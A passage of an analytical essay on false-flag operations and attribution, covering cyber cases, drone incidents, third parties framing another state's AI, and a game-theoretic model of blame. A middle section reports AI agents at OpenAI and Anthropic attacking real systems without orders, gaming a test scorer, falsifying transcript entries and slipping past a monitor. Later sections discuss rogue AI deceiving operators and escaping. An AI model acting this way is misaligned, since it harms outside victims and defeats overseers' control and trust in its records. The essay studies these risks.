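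Investigators also found a second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on the Olympic hotels. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay from this version, apparently because they were in a hurry. Its header looked genuine, probably because they had forgotten to fake it.

Kaspersky had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February but held back because it looked "too good to be true". The next day, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the program's resemblance to so many unrelated ones might be a sign of a false flag. Kaspersky published its proof on 8 March. Its researcher Vitaly Kamluk told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence to identify attackers before. The hackers must have expected an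 expert to find it, and people tend to trust evidence that took effort to find.

The proof removed the main evidence against North Korea but did not identify the attacker. According to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the British government blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the Games. The attackers may not have needed anyone to believe North Korea was guilty. The Star's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) mentions that such forgeries can also be used to make people distrust security researchers in general. Some analysts had also seen similarities to Chinese groups, and a victim who suspects three countries is unlikely to punish any of them. That would suit a saboteur who wants to escape punishment, but C needs B to blame A.

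Turla, a Russian hacking group, did not have to forge anything because it used tools stolen from Iranian government hackers, almost certainly without their knowledge. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, working with the American National Security Agency, described the operation in *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019). Turla had broken into the Iranians' systems and taken files, passwords, lists of victims and the code for building their tools. It tested the tools on computers it already controlled, then used them against new targets. It also sent commands through the Iranians' own servers.

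These attacks would have looked Iranian to a victim, even after a close examination of the software, because Iranians very likely wrote it. Similarly, if C hijacked A's drones to attack B, B could examine every part and find nothing false, because only who gives the orders would have changed.

Turla gave itself away by how it used the Iranian tools. The British centre had found them on some computers next to Snake, a tool that analysts already knew as Turla's. In some cases a program had been installed from an address linked to Iran and later taken over from one linked to Turla. Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for back doors that the Iranians had left behind, and a log of the search survived on one victim's machine. Turla could use the back doors but knew only some of their locations, while the Iranians would have had much less need to search.

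The centre described the tools in November 2017 as part of Turla's equipment and announced their Iranian origin nearly two years later. The Moscow Times' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) quotes the centre's director of operations, Paul Chichester, as saying the Russians wanted to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them". But British officials knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result. Turla was after information and probably used the disguise as a precaution in case someone noticed. In July 2026, the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) went further, linking the group to a particular centre of the FSB, Russia's security service.

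Investigators can also suspect the wrong country when nobody has planted false evidence. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems as the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier towards Iraq. The intruders came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the timing, route and choice of targets made officials ask whether Iraq was attacking. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic cyberattack the Pentagon had seen.

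Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Hamre said that after about a week they were fairly sure they were dealing with ordinary hackers, but they couldn't rule out Iraq because of the foreign connection. Two more weeks of tracing led them to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them. One of the boys said he had done it for the power.

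The tracing depended on help from outside the government. Harvard handed over its system records, and a private citizen whose computer the hackers had used changed its settings so that it would stop deleting its logs. In May, the Clinton administration gave the FBI a centre to coordinate such investigations. The hackers had not tried to implicate Iraq, but the timing and route of their attacks cast suspicion on it. A deliberate impostor could have waited for a crisis and relied on the news to create much of that suspicion.

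### Drones over NATO countries

The most recent suspicions concern drones. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course. Officials and commentators have since given incompatible accounts of who is really behind the drones that come down in NATO countries, or who might be behind future ones.

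In July 2026, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, warned that Russia might attack Poland or the Baltic states with captured Ukrainian drones and blame Kyiv, as Ткачук (2026) reported in *Россия может атаковать Польшу и Балтию "украинскими" дронами*. The aim would be to undermine the allies' trust in Ukraine, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія хоче підставити Україну перед НАТО* (2026). The institute supports neither Russia's war nor its version of events.

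In August, the Russian envoy Rodion Miroshnik said that Ukrainian drones were falling in the Baltic states, Poland, Romania and Greece, and that NATO preferred to blame Russia for them. Колиниченко (2026) reported his remarks for Russian state media in *Мирошник рассказал об истинной цели падения дронов ВСУ в Европе*. In October, Fazi (2026) asked in *The "Russian hybrid war" narrative* whether the European Union and NATO were themselves waging psychological warfare on their own populations.

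None of these claims amounts to an established false flag, but they show that a drone's make is weak evidence of who sent it. If a Ukrainian drone comes down in Lithuania, Ukraine may have lost control of it, or Russia may have captured it months earlier and sent it there. The airframe could look the same in either case, so it could fit either government's account.

In September 2026, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, accused Russia of planning drone strikes on NATO members that it would pass off as mistakes, perhaps to test whether the alliance would respond (Katola, 2026, *Russia plans "accidental" drone strikes on NATO countries, Tusk says*). This would not be a false flag, because Russia would admit that the drones were its own and lie only about its intentions. But it matters to anyone who wants to fake a malfunction, because if B already suspects A of staging accidents, B may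 treat C's raid as an attack even if C makes it look like a malfunction.

### The cases nobody has found

| Case | Suspected or framed party | What the impostor used | What exposed the truth | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Susannah, 1954 | Egyptian dissidents | Anonymous bombings | An informer and a faulty firebomb | Under four weeks |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Nothing; coincidence of timing and route | Tracing the intrusions to teenagers | Three weeks |
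| Hoax call, 2008 | India | A minister's name | Rice's call to the real minister | Hours; a year to name a caller publicly |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State | A group's name and propaganda | Technical traces and links to APT28 | Two months; ten years to a formal accusation |
| AWD News story, 2016 | Israel | An invented quotation | Israel's denial | Four days |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea | A copied file header | A mismatch between header and program | A month; over two and a half years to a formal accusation |
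| Turla, disclosed 2019 | Iran | Genuine Iranian tools and servers | Turla's own tools and its search for back doors | Nearly two years after the first British advisory |

Every deception in the table eventually failed, but the table could not include a false flag that fully worked, because everyone would still be blaming the wrong party. Its six false flags therefore can't show how often such operations are exposed. Suppose they were the only ones ever exposed. If nine in ten are exposed, there have been about seven in all, but if only one in ten is, there have been about sixty, and 54 are still blamed on the wrong party.

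Maurer made much the same point about cyberattacks. He thought it would take years to learn which were false flags, except for the few that a major state investigated fully, using spies and intercepted communications as well as technical evidence. Most of the cases above involved such a state or a large security company. A small country that suffered a modest attack might wrongly blame a neighbour and never find out.

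A false flag that started a war between two great powers would attract more investigators than any other, so the lack of a known example is somewhat better evidence that such cases are rare. It is not conclusive, because the war would destroy records and kill witnesses, and the winners might not want to hear that they had fought the wrong enemy. The German false flag at Gleiwitz was exposed in court because Germany lost the war.

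The figures in the last column are less reassuring for a victim, who may have to respond before the deception is exposed, than for a historian. France could wait two months to learn who had attacked a television station because nobody was about to bomb a new target in response. But in 2008, Pakistan had armed aircraft over its capital before anyone had asked the real Mukherjee whether he had called.

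## Who could stage an attack that looks like another state's AI, and why would they?

C can make A's AI look responsible for an attack on B by imitating A's system, making A's real system misbehave, or fabricating evidence of an attack. How much of this C can do, and why it would try, depends on whether C is a state, an armed group or an AI acting on its own.

### Imitation, tampering and fabrication

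In the invented raid, C imitated A's drones, using ones that looked and flew like them but had never belonged to A. A can count its own aircraft, find that none is missing and invite B to check. B may distrust the count, even though it is correct.

Imitating another state's hackers has become easier. In the experiments reported in *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents took on the published profiles of known state hacking groups. The paper concludes that anyone with such an agent could, without special expertise, leave traces matching another country's group with 55 to 80 percent precision. A match with a published profile is therefore weaker evidence of who carried out an attack than it used to be.

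Imitating a particular attacker is still easier than doing damage. On a simulated military network divided into closed-off segments, the same agents broke into no computers in nine of ten runs. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so similar agents would probably do better today.

If C makes A's own drones attack the radar, the count implicates A, and the wreckage and code are as genuine as the Iranian tools that Turla stole. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework that divides attribution into three questions, each needing its own answer: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded it. After tampering, the true answer to the first two is A. B's investigators then look for a commander. They may find no one, whether the drones malfunctioned and had no commander or C took control of them and presumably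 hid it.

This makes tampering the hardest of the three to disprove. A can clear itself only by showing that somebody interfered, and a search that finds no interference proves little. Suppose B considers malfunction and tampering equally likely, and a thorough search would detect tampering 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, B should still put the chance of tampering at about 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). B's leaders may instead take the clean result as proof that A's AI was at fault. If A does find traces of an intruder, B has to consider that A may have planted them.

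A frightened government is likely to be less cautious than international law about attributing an attack to another state. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, the fact that an operation came from a government's own network is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. Even when nobody has forged evidence, it can be unclear who ordered an operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* applied its three questions to a Chinese hacking case and found no answer to the last, because no public record documents who gives the orders.

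Tampering is also the hardest route for C, which has to get into a military system that A guards. A will search that system more thoroughly than anyone else could, and one mistake by C could give A the proof it needs.

Fabrication requires the least access. C produces false records, recordings or messages that describe an attack by A's AI. If no attack took place, B can check that its radar is still standing. The method works better when something has really gone wrong and nobody knows why. Suppose a fire destroys the radar, and a forged internal report then surfaces in which A's engineers admit to losing control of some drones. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly suggest in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an attacker could use AI to produce disinformation about who was responsible.

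### A third state

Kahn's ambitious and desperate powers already had reasons to want a war between their rivals. A staged AI accident also offers C smaller gains. B might break off talks with A, or A might ground its drones for six months while its engineers look for a fault that does not exist. A government that would never deliberately risk a world war might stage an accident for these gains, and then start a war anyway because B reacted more strongly than it expected.

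AI has made the means for such an attack easier to acquire. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have seldom had large strategic effects: attackers could not predict what their operations would do, had to work through complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts. He thinks the shortage of experts has held attackers back the most, and he expects AI agents to help more with that than with the other two problems.

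Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* discusses agents that could run, from start to finish, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A Chinese state-sponsored group came part of the way in 2025, when it used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets around the world and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work.

Small states have their own reasons to build such agents. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, described a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the network. They thought this would appeal to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent, but found that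 existing AI tools could handle nearly every stage of an attack with little help. They also expected states to rush these agents into service before testing them fully. A country that builds an agent for deterrence could also use it to frame another state. If A has rushed its own agent into service, a story that the agent went out of control will sound quite believable.

AI does not obviously improve C's ability to predict the result. Like an ordinary saboteur, C needs to know what the attack will break, but it also needs to know how B will react. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), victims of cyberattacks have mostly held back or retaliated in kind, with some arrests and sanctions, and have rarely used military force. If C shuts down B's power grid for a day in A's name, B may shut down A's grid for a day and go no further.

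C could try again, though, and AI makes repeated attempts easy. The same work warns that more attacks raise the chance that one of them provokes a military response. Suppose each intrusion has a 1 percent chance of provoking one and a 2 percent chance of exposing C. After fifty intrusions, the chance of at least one military response is about 40 percent, but the chance of at least one exposure is about 64 percent. Repetition therefore helps C only if each intrusion is more likely to provoke a military response than to expose C.

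Getting caught has worse consequences when the provocation is larger. A state caught in a minor intrusion can expect sanctions and public condemnation, which several governments have evidently decided to accept. If C is caught trying to start a war between A and B, it has two powerful enemies with a shared grievance. C cannot easily limit the penalty by staging a milder attack, because one that A and B would forgive probably wouldn't start a war.

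C might have a proxy carry out the attack to protect itself. Dubber and Lazar advise governments never to give autonomous cyber agents to proxies, which may lack the discipline to control them. They also cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools developed by the American National Security Agency. Criminals and others quickly began using those tools. If C's agent escaped in the same way, C would have released a real rogue AI.

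### An armed group

An armed group may want a war because its enemies would be too busy fighting each other to hunt it, or because it expects to find recruits in the places the war devastates. It usually has no capital city that B could bomb in retaliation. If it already expects B to attack it on sight, it has little more to lose if B discovers the frame-up. The people who live around the group and any government that shelters it could still lose a great deal.

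Exposure need not ruin the plan. If B discovers that a group staged the raid, it may ask who armed the group, and A will be high on the list of suspects. A, which C framed as a careless owner of drones, could end up accused of sponsoring terrorists instead.

It is less clear whether such a group could carry out the attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reviews what armed groups have learned to do. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members also reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had begun to multiply before those reports. The paper concludes that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but AI knowledge has not. A cartel that can drop a grenade from a drone is still far from being able to imitate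 another country's autonomous fleet convincingly.

There is more evidence of groups using AI to plan. Kempkey and colleagues point to documented plots in which attackers used AI, and think this help will probably lead to more attempts and more successes. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because a planner still has to obtain weapons and get them to the target. They found little evidence that AI has helped separate groups coordinate, and no precedent for cooperation that would have been impossible without it. They estimate only the direction of these changes, not their size, and their estimates depend on such groups getting capable AI.

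*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of who might secretly corrupt AI systems, rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed, since small budgets and modest skills push them towards crude methods. It ranks criminals who work for money lower as suspects because ransomware pays better.

An armed group is therefore more plausible as an imitator or fabricator than as a tamperer. But even to imitate a malfunction well, the group has to know how A's drones behave when they malfunction, which A keeps secret and money can't easily buy. A state with a good intelligence service might find out, but an armed group would probably have to guess and hope that B's analysts don't know either.

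Chatbots and freely downloadable models may narrow the gap between states and small groups. If an AI agent can copy a hacking group's habits without expert help, a few determined people can plant false evidence on a network. They might not deceive a major power for long, but Omar Saeed Sheikh's hoax required only a telephone and a few hours.

### AI agents that attacked without orders

In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues) proposed ways to detect AI systems that had escaped human control. The paper noted that its methods could not be tested on real incidents because nobody had confirmed one. Within weeks, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

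OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

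Hugging Face could not tell whose AI had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Staff had used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had powered the attack. This seems to be usual for victims. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), people harmed by an AI agent can see what it did to them but have no direct way to connect it to the person or company running it.

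OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents. On 21 July, it said publicly that they were responsible.

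For about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI was in the same position as A's leaders, who cannot be sure whether their drones flew the raid. If OpenAI had denied involvement on 17 July, it would have been sincere but wrong. If a forger had copied the agents instead, OpenAI would have needed the same internal search to show that it was innocent, and Hugging Face would have had to trust the result.

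Some of the agents had also worked on falsifying the records that such a search relies on. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts he and the METR investigators examined contained false entries that agents had produced on purpose. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the investigators saw no successful change to the master copies. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But if A offers B its drones' flight records as proof, B now has a reason to ask whether the drones could have altered them.

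After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

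Anthropic's first search missed a seven-month-old break-in, even though the company held every record and was under no threat of being bombed. A government that says it has checked its systems may likewise be honest but have missed something.

All four cases began as hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

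In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed two faults: the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued their task even when this could do harm. The company had first believed the models simply mistook the internet for a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation as too generous. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions there.

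These incidents make C's cover story more believable. Before 2026, a government that blamed an attack on a runaway AI would have had to explain why that would happen. Now B's analysts can cite several cases, including one in which an AI went after the wrong target because of a shared name.

Investigators traced all of these attacks, but they had help that B might not get. The companies kept detailed logs and admitted what they found. OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, onto its premises for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Even so, METR notes that a small part of the activity was missing from the data and that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. A's defence ministry would be unlikely to let B's experts inspect its drone software during a crisis.

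No agent in these cases tried to make its attack look like another country's, and none seems to have wanted a quarrel between states. The cases show that an AI can attack outsiders without orders, but none is an example of an AI acting as a catalyst.

### Could an AI set two states against each other?

The usual argument for such a motive is indirect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates a common claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, resources and the ability to survive, because these would help it achieve the goal. An AI that expected A and B to shut it down might then gain from a war between them, as Kahn's ambitious power would. Generous and colleagues add that a powerful rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", since it might not weigh losses as a government does.

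Published scenarios describe such attacks less often than one might expect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five stories about how AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one, two countries have given their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and a small border violation grows into a world war that no third party planned. In another, an AI seizes the internet and many of the world's robots, but it announces this openly, and people fight over whether to accept its rule.

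In the fictional story closest to a frame-up, a robotics firm is in trouble with its own government for attacking a foreign country without permission. It secretly launches a cyberattack on that government, partly to distract it and partly to make it more willing to fight the foreign country. The government traces the attack to the firm and sends in the army, but the result is still a catastrophe.

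One objection to scenarios in which an AI provokes a war is that they assume the AI's motive. An AI could have a general reason to seek power without having a reason to start a war, which could destroy the data centres, power stations and chip factories it needs. A frightened government might also switch off every system it could reach. The AI would have to expect to survive all this and to gain more than it could by staying quiet. Dubber and Lazar argue more broadly that writing on loss of control often shows that a disaster is conceivable without explaining how it would come about.

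The other difficulty is that an AI that still works for somebody has to deceive its operators before, during and after the attack, as well as deceiving A and B. A government that stages a false flag also has to deceive A and B, but its own officers can plan the operation together in private. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a nuclear command system shows its operators perfect records of secure authentication while it moves towards a launch. The agents at OpenAI made some attempts to falsify their records, but got no further than tests.

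An escaped AI no longer has operators to deceive, but it needs computers to run on. Much of the most capable AI runs on a few large providers' machines, and Bollinger and colleagues say its traffic there might reveal it. They add that outsiders can see less as an AI moves from rented computers to private ones. Dubber and Lazar think an agent could eventually spread over many machines, but concede that slow and unreliable connections between the machines would limit it.

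Both objections are weaker if the AI has no ambitions of its own. Suppose C's intelligence service tells an AI agent to weaken the cooperation between A and B, and the agent decides to do so by staging a drone accident. Nobody at the service ordered a false flag or would have approved one. The agent's motive comes from its assignment, much as the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face for the sake of a test score. The agent may not need to deceive its operators either, if they don't read its records until a week later. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as a simulation.

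An AI could also make a crisis worse without staging an attack. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models playing national leaders treated a rival's accidents as deliberate and never explained their own. Such behavior would help a third party trying to provoke a conflict between two states.

If an AI did stage the raid, B's investigators would be blaming the wrong owner for a real rogue AI attack. Any sign that a machine had acted without human orders would be genuine, and only the signs pointing to A would be false. A would search its systems and find nothing, which B would have trouble believing. C's government could honestly deny involvement, as OpenAI could have done on 17 July. C might then discover the truth in its own records and have to decide whether to tell B.

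## Which state would an impostor choose to frame?

In the invented raid, C framed A because A was B's only rival. Suppose instead that B has several hostile neighbours with armed drones, and C could imitate any of them. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) worked out mathematically which one an impostor would choose. They were thinking of cyberattacks, but their model fits any attack when the attacker's identity is in doubt, and they mention the soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in 2014.

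### How the defender decides whom to blame

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the target, the servers the attack came from and the style of the code. The signal is noisy, so the same evidence can follow attacks by different states, or no attack at all. The defender can then retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

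A defender can make three kinds of mistake. The first is a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate Russians. The second is missing a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges. The third is misidentifying the attacker. In the Solar Sunrise case, by one account, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it traced the hacking to teenagers.

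An attacker gains something from a successful attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party. Retaliating against an innocent party gives it y − 1, which is always a loss because y is less than 1. A defender that believes a suspect is guilty with probability β expects y − (1 − β) from retaliating, so it retaliates if β is greater than 1 − y. If y is 1/4, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

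After the defender has seen signal s, its belief that attacker i is guilty is

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) ÷ [n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s))]

Here n is the number of potential attackers, γ is the probability that one of them gets an opportunity, and pᵢ is the probability that attacker i would use it. The probability of seeing signal s is πᵢ(s) if i attacked and π₀(s) if nobody did. The sum Σ runs over all the potential attackers. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It divides the probability that i attacked and produced s by the probability of seeing s for any reason.

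If false alarms never happen, π₀(s) is zero and the formula simplifies to pᵢπᵢ(s) divided by the sum of pⱼπⱼ(s) over all the attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and C are the only suspects and each would take 20 percent of its opportunities to attack. B finds wreckage that is three times as likely after an attack by A as after one by C, so B should be 75 percent sure that A did it. If A were more aggressive and took 40 percent of its opportunities, B should be 86 percent sure of A after finding the same wreckage, and B's suspicion of C would drop from 25 percent to 14 percent.

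### Why one aggressive state shelters the others

B now blames A more readily, so C becomes less suspect without doing anything. C therefore faces less retaliation for any attack it makes, and it attacks more often. C's attacks then take some suspicion off A, which also has less retaliation to fear, so a rise in one attacker's aggression makes all of them more aggressive.

This spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with one another. If all of them double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

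B therefore can't safely ignore its less aggressive neighbours. If it assumed that every attack came from A, all the others could attack without facing retaliation. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky says that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake". He gives the example of a United States that always retaliates against Russia and China, which would leave North Korea and Iran free to attack.

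### When better detection weakens deterrence

B might buy more sensors, but whether that helps depends on what the sensors reveal. The paper shows this in an example with made-up numbers, where Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In each period, either Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can, or neither can, with equal probability. Iran retaliates if it is more than 3/4 sure that a suspect is guilty.

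At first Israel attacks at four in five of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half, because both hold back when they have little to gain. The evidence points to Israel after two thirds of Israeli attacks and one third of Saudi attacks. It points to Saudi Arabia after another third of Saudi attacks, and never after an Israeli one. Iran fails to detect the remaining third of each country's attacks. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran's belief in Israel's guilt is (4/5 × 2/3) ÷ (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3), which is 16/21, or about 76 percent. This is just above the threshold, so Iran retaliates. It also retaliates when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, because it is then certain that Saudi Arabia attacked.

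Then Iran gets better at detection and catches the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, Saudi Arabia would be guilty only 5 times in 13 when the evidence pointed to it, so Iran stops acting on that evidence. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. That doubles the number of Saudi attacks that look Israeli, so when the evidence points to Israel, Iran's confidence that Israel is guilty falls to 62 percent. Iran stops acting on that evidence too, and Israel begins to attack whenever it can. Iran now detects every Israeli attack but punishes none of them, and the chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 percent to 67 percent.

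Better identification can backfire too. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but they can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, they are less sure that North Korea was responsible, and the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, retaliation without the snippet falls from two thirds of cases to one third, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender who seeks too much certainty can end up worse off. If A's drones usually carried such a marker, its absence would make B hesitate to blame A, which would make it harder for C to frame A but would also encourage A to attack.

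In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if it is then clear who launched them. But detecting an attack without knowing whom to blame can be worse than missing it. The paper argues that if Solar Sunrise made American officials reluctant to respond to genuine Iraqi attacks, they would have been better off unable to detect teenage hackers.

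### What makes a state worth imitating

So far nobody has forged anything, and C has only benefited from A's reputation. In the next version of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. The model is limited to one impostor because several might copy the same state only because the others were doing so, and there would no longer be a single answer. If the imitation fails, the evidence points at random to somebody else, possibly the impostor.

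According to their Proposition 6, the impostor will imitate a state more often, other things equal, if that state is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to mimic.

Aggressiveness matters because B readily believes evidence against a state that attacks often. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a National Interest article by the same authors for a wider audience, applies this to the Russian attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was an attractive state for Russia to frame because people already suspected it after the hacking of Sony Pictures.

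Detection works in a similar way. Suppose A and another neighbour, D, attack equally often, but B notices nearly all of A's attacks and only half of D's. When B notices an attack, A is more likely than D to be responsible.

An impostor should prefer to frame a state whose attacks are easy to identify. If A's real attacks nearly always leave evidence pointing to A, B will usually be right to trust such evidence, so a forgery can pass as genuine. If D's real attacks often look like another state's, there is less genuine evidence against D, and a forgery makes up a larger share of the total.

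Multiplying a rival's aggressiveness by B's rates of detection and identification gives the share of the rival's opportunities that lead to an attack B correctly traces to it. In another invented example, A and D each use 20 percent of their opportunities to attack. B detects 90 percent of A's attacks and correctly identifies 90 percent of those, but both figures are only 50 percent for D. About 16 percent of A's opportunities therefore lead to an attack that B correctly traces to A, compared with 5 percent for D. If C framed A instead of D, its forgery would have about three times as much genuine evidence to blend in with.

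A state that is easy to mimic is attractive because a failed forgery may point back to C. The authors suggest that this could favour framing states with less sophisticated weapons. AI is probably making more hacking groups easy to mimic, judging by how well the agents in *Synthetic APTs* copied them. But states seldom differ only in how easy they are to mimic, and the features that make a state's attacks easy to identify may also be hard to copy.

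If the impostor, C, always framed A, B would learn that evidence against A often comes from C, so in the model C may imitate several states instead. China may have benefited from doubt about who was behind an attack, because its reputation made it a tempting state to frame and so made its own attacks easier to deny. Investigators traced two large hacking campaigns, Titan Rain and GhostNet, to China, but could not rule out that another state had worked through Chinese computers to mislead them. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think that concern about false flags was a key reason.

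### When the suspect has unreliable machines

The paper does not discuss rogue AI, so applying it here is an inference. The attackers it describes choose whether to attack and can be deterred by the threat of retaliation, unlike a malfunctioning drone. But B's belief depends on how often attacks come from A's systems, and an attack that nobody ordered affects that belief as much as one that A's leaders planned. A state with peaceful leaders and unreliable drones could therefore look as aggressive as a hostile one. Its leaders would also find it harder to reduce suspicion, because ordering fewer attacks would not prevent malfunctions. They would have to ground or repair the drones.

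More invented figures show how this would affect B's judgement of the raid. Before examining the wreckage, B gives a weight of 3 to A having ordered the raid, 3 to A's AI having gone rogue and 4 to a third party. A's signature, such as the code and flight pattern of its drones, appears with probability 0.9 if A's system carried out the raid, and with probability 0.1 if a third party did, since it is hard to forge.

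When B finds the signature, the weight for each of A's two possibilities becomes 3 × 0.9, or 2.7, and the weight for a third party becomes 4 × 0.1, or 0.4. The chance that a third party did it is 0.4 ÷ 5.8, or about 7 percent, down from 40 percent before B looked. The table shows the same calculation for easier forgery and for a state whose AI has a record of misbehaving.

| Weights (ordered, rogue, third party) | Chance that forging succeeds | A ordered it | A's AI went rogue | Third party |
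|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 | 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| 3, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| 3, 6, 4 | 0.1 | 32% | 64% | 5% |
| 3, 6, 4 | 0.6 | 26% | 51% | 23% |

The signature is equally likely whether A ordered the attack or its AI went rogue, so B needs other evidence to tell whether A meant to attack.

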